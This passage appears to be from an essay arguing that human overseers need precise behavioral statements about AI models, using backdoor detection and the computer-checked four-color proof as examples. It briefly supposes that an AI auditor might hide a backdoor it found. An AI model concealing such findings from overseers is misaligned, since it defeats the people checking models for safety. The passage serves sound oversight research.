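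For now, AI systems don't read weights well enough to make theories unnecessary. Much like people, they seem to recognize familiar structures and need experiments for the rest. That could change quickly, so the more lasting question is whether people would still need a theory if AI systems could read any network.

### What human overseers need

Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand itself before we understand it, so working on a theory has little point. They reply that theory is already useful in designing and training networks, and they doubt that AI systems will suddenly solve the theory of deep learning on their own. They expect that, for some time, human experts will make the main advances with AI's help. Finally, people who care about safety will want some human oversight of AI systems, unless they trust those systems to monitor themselves. A theory that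 people can follow gives overseers a place to start.

The reply about usefulness is right for now, but it gives no reason for people rather than machines to do the work later. The prediction that experts will stay involved may not hold for long. Only the argument from oversight would still hold if an AI system understood networks better than any person does.

If such a system examines a new model and reports a backdoor, it can also tell us the trigger. We can type it in and see what happens without understanding how the system found it. But if the system reports that there is no backdoor, we have no trigger to test. We could check its record on models with deliberately planted backdoors, as Kabra and colleagues did, but that tells us little about kinds of backdoor that nobody has thought of planting. A good record is even weaker evidence if the system itself might want to hide something.

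A proof would be better, and people needn't understand every step of one. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check far more cases than anyone could check by hand. Mathematicians have since confirmed the theorem with a program that verifies each step of the logic. Everybody can understand what the theorem says, even though hardly anybody can hold the proof in their head.

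Human overseers therefore don't always need a theory of *why* a network behaves well, but they need a statement, in terms they understand, of what it will do and under which conditions. Without one, they can't tell whether a machine has checked the right thing. For maps, this statement takes one sentence, but nobody has an equally precise statement of what it means for a chatbot to be honest or safe. A formal behavioral theory can supply part of such a statement by naming the input features that matter and the range over which the claim holds.

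The theory that Simon and colleagues hope for would help with this only indirectly. They compare it to physics, while they compare studying a network's internal mechanisms to biology and studying its abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place their own work furthest from psychology. They also argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. But a regulator who wants to know how many harmful examples it takes to weaken a model's safety training needs a description of the model's behavior, and would have little use for a law about how fast the training error falls.
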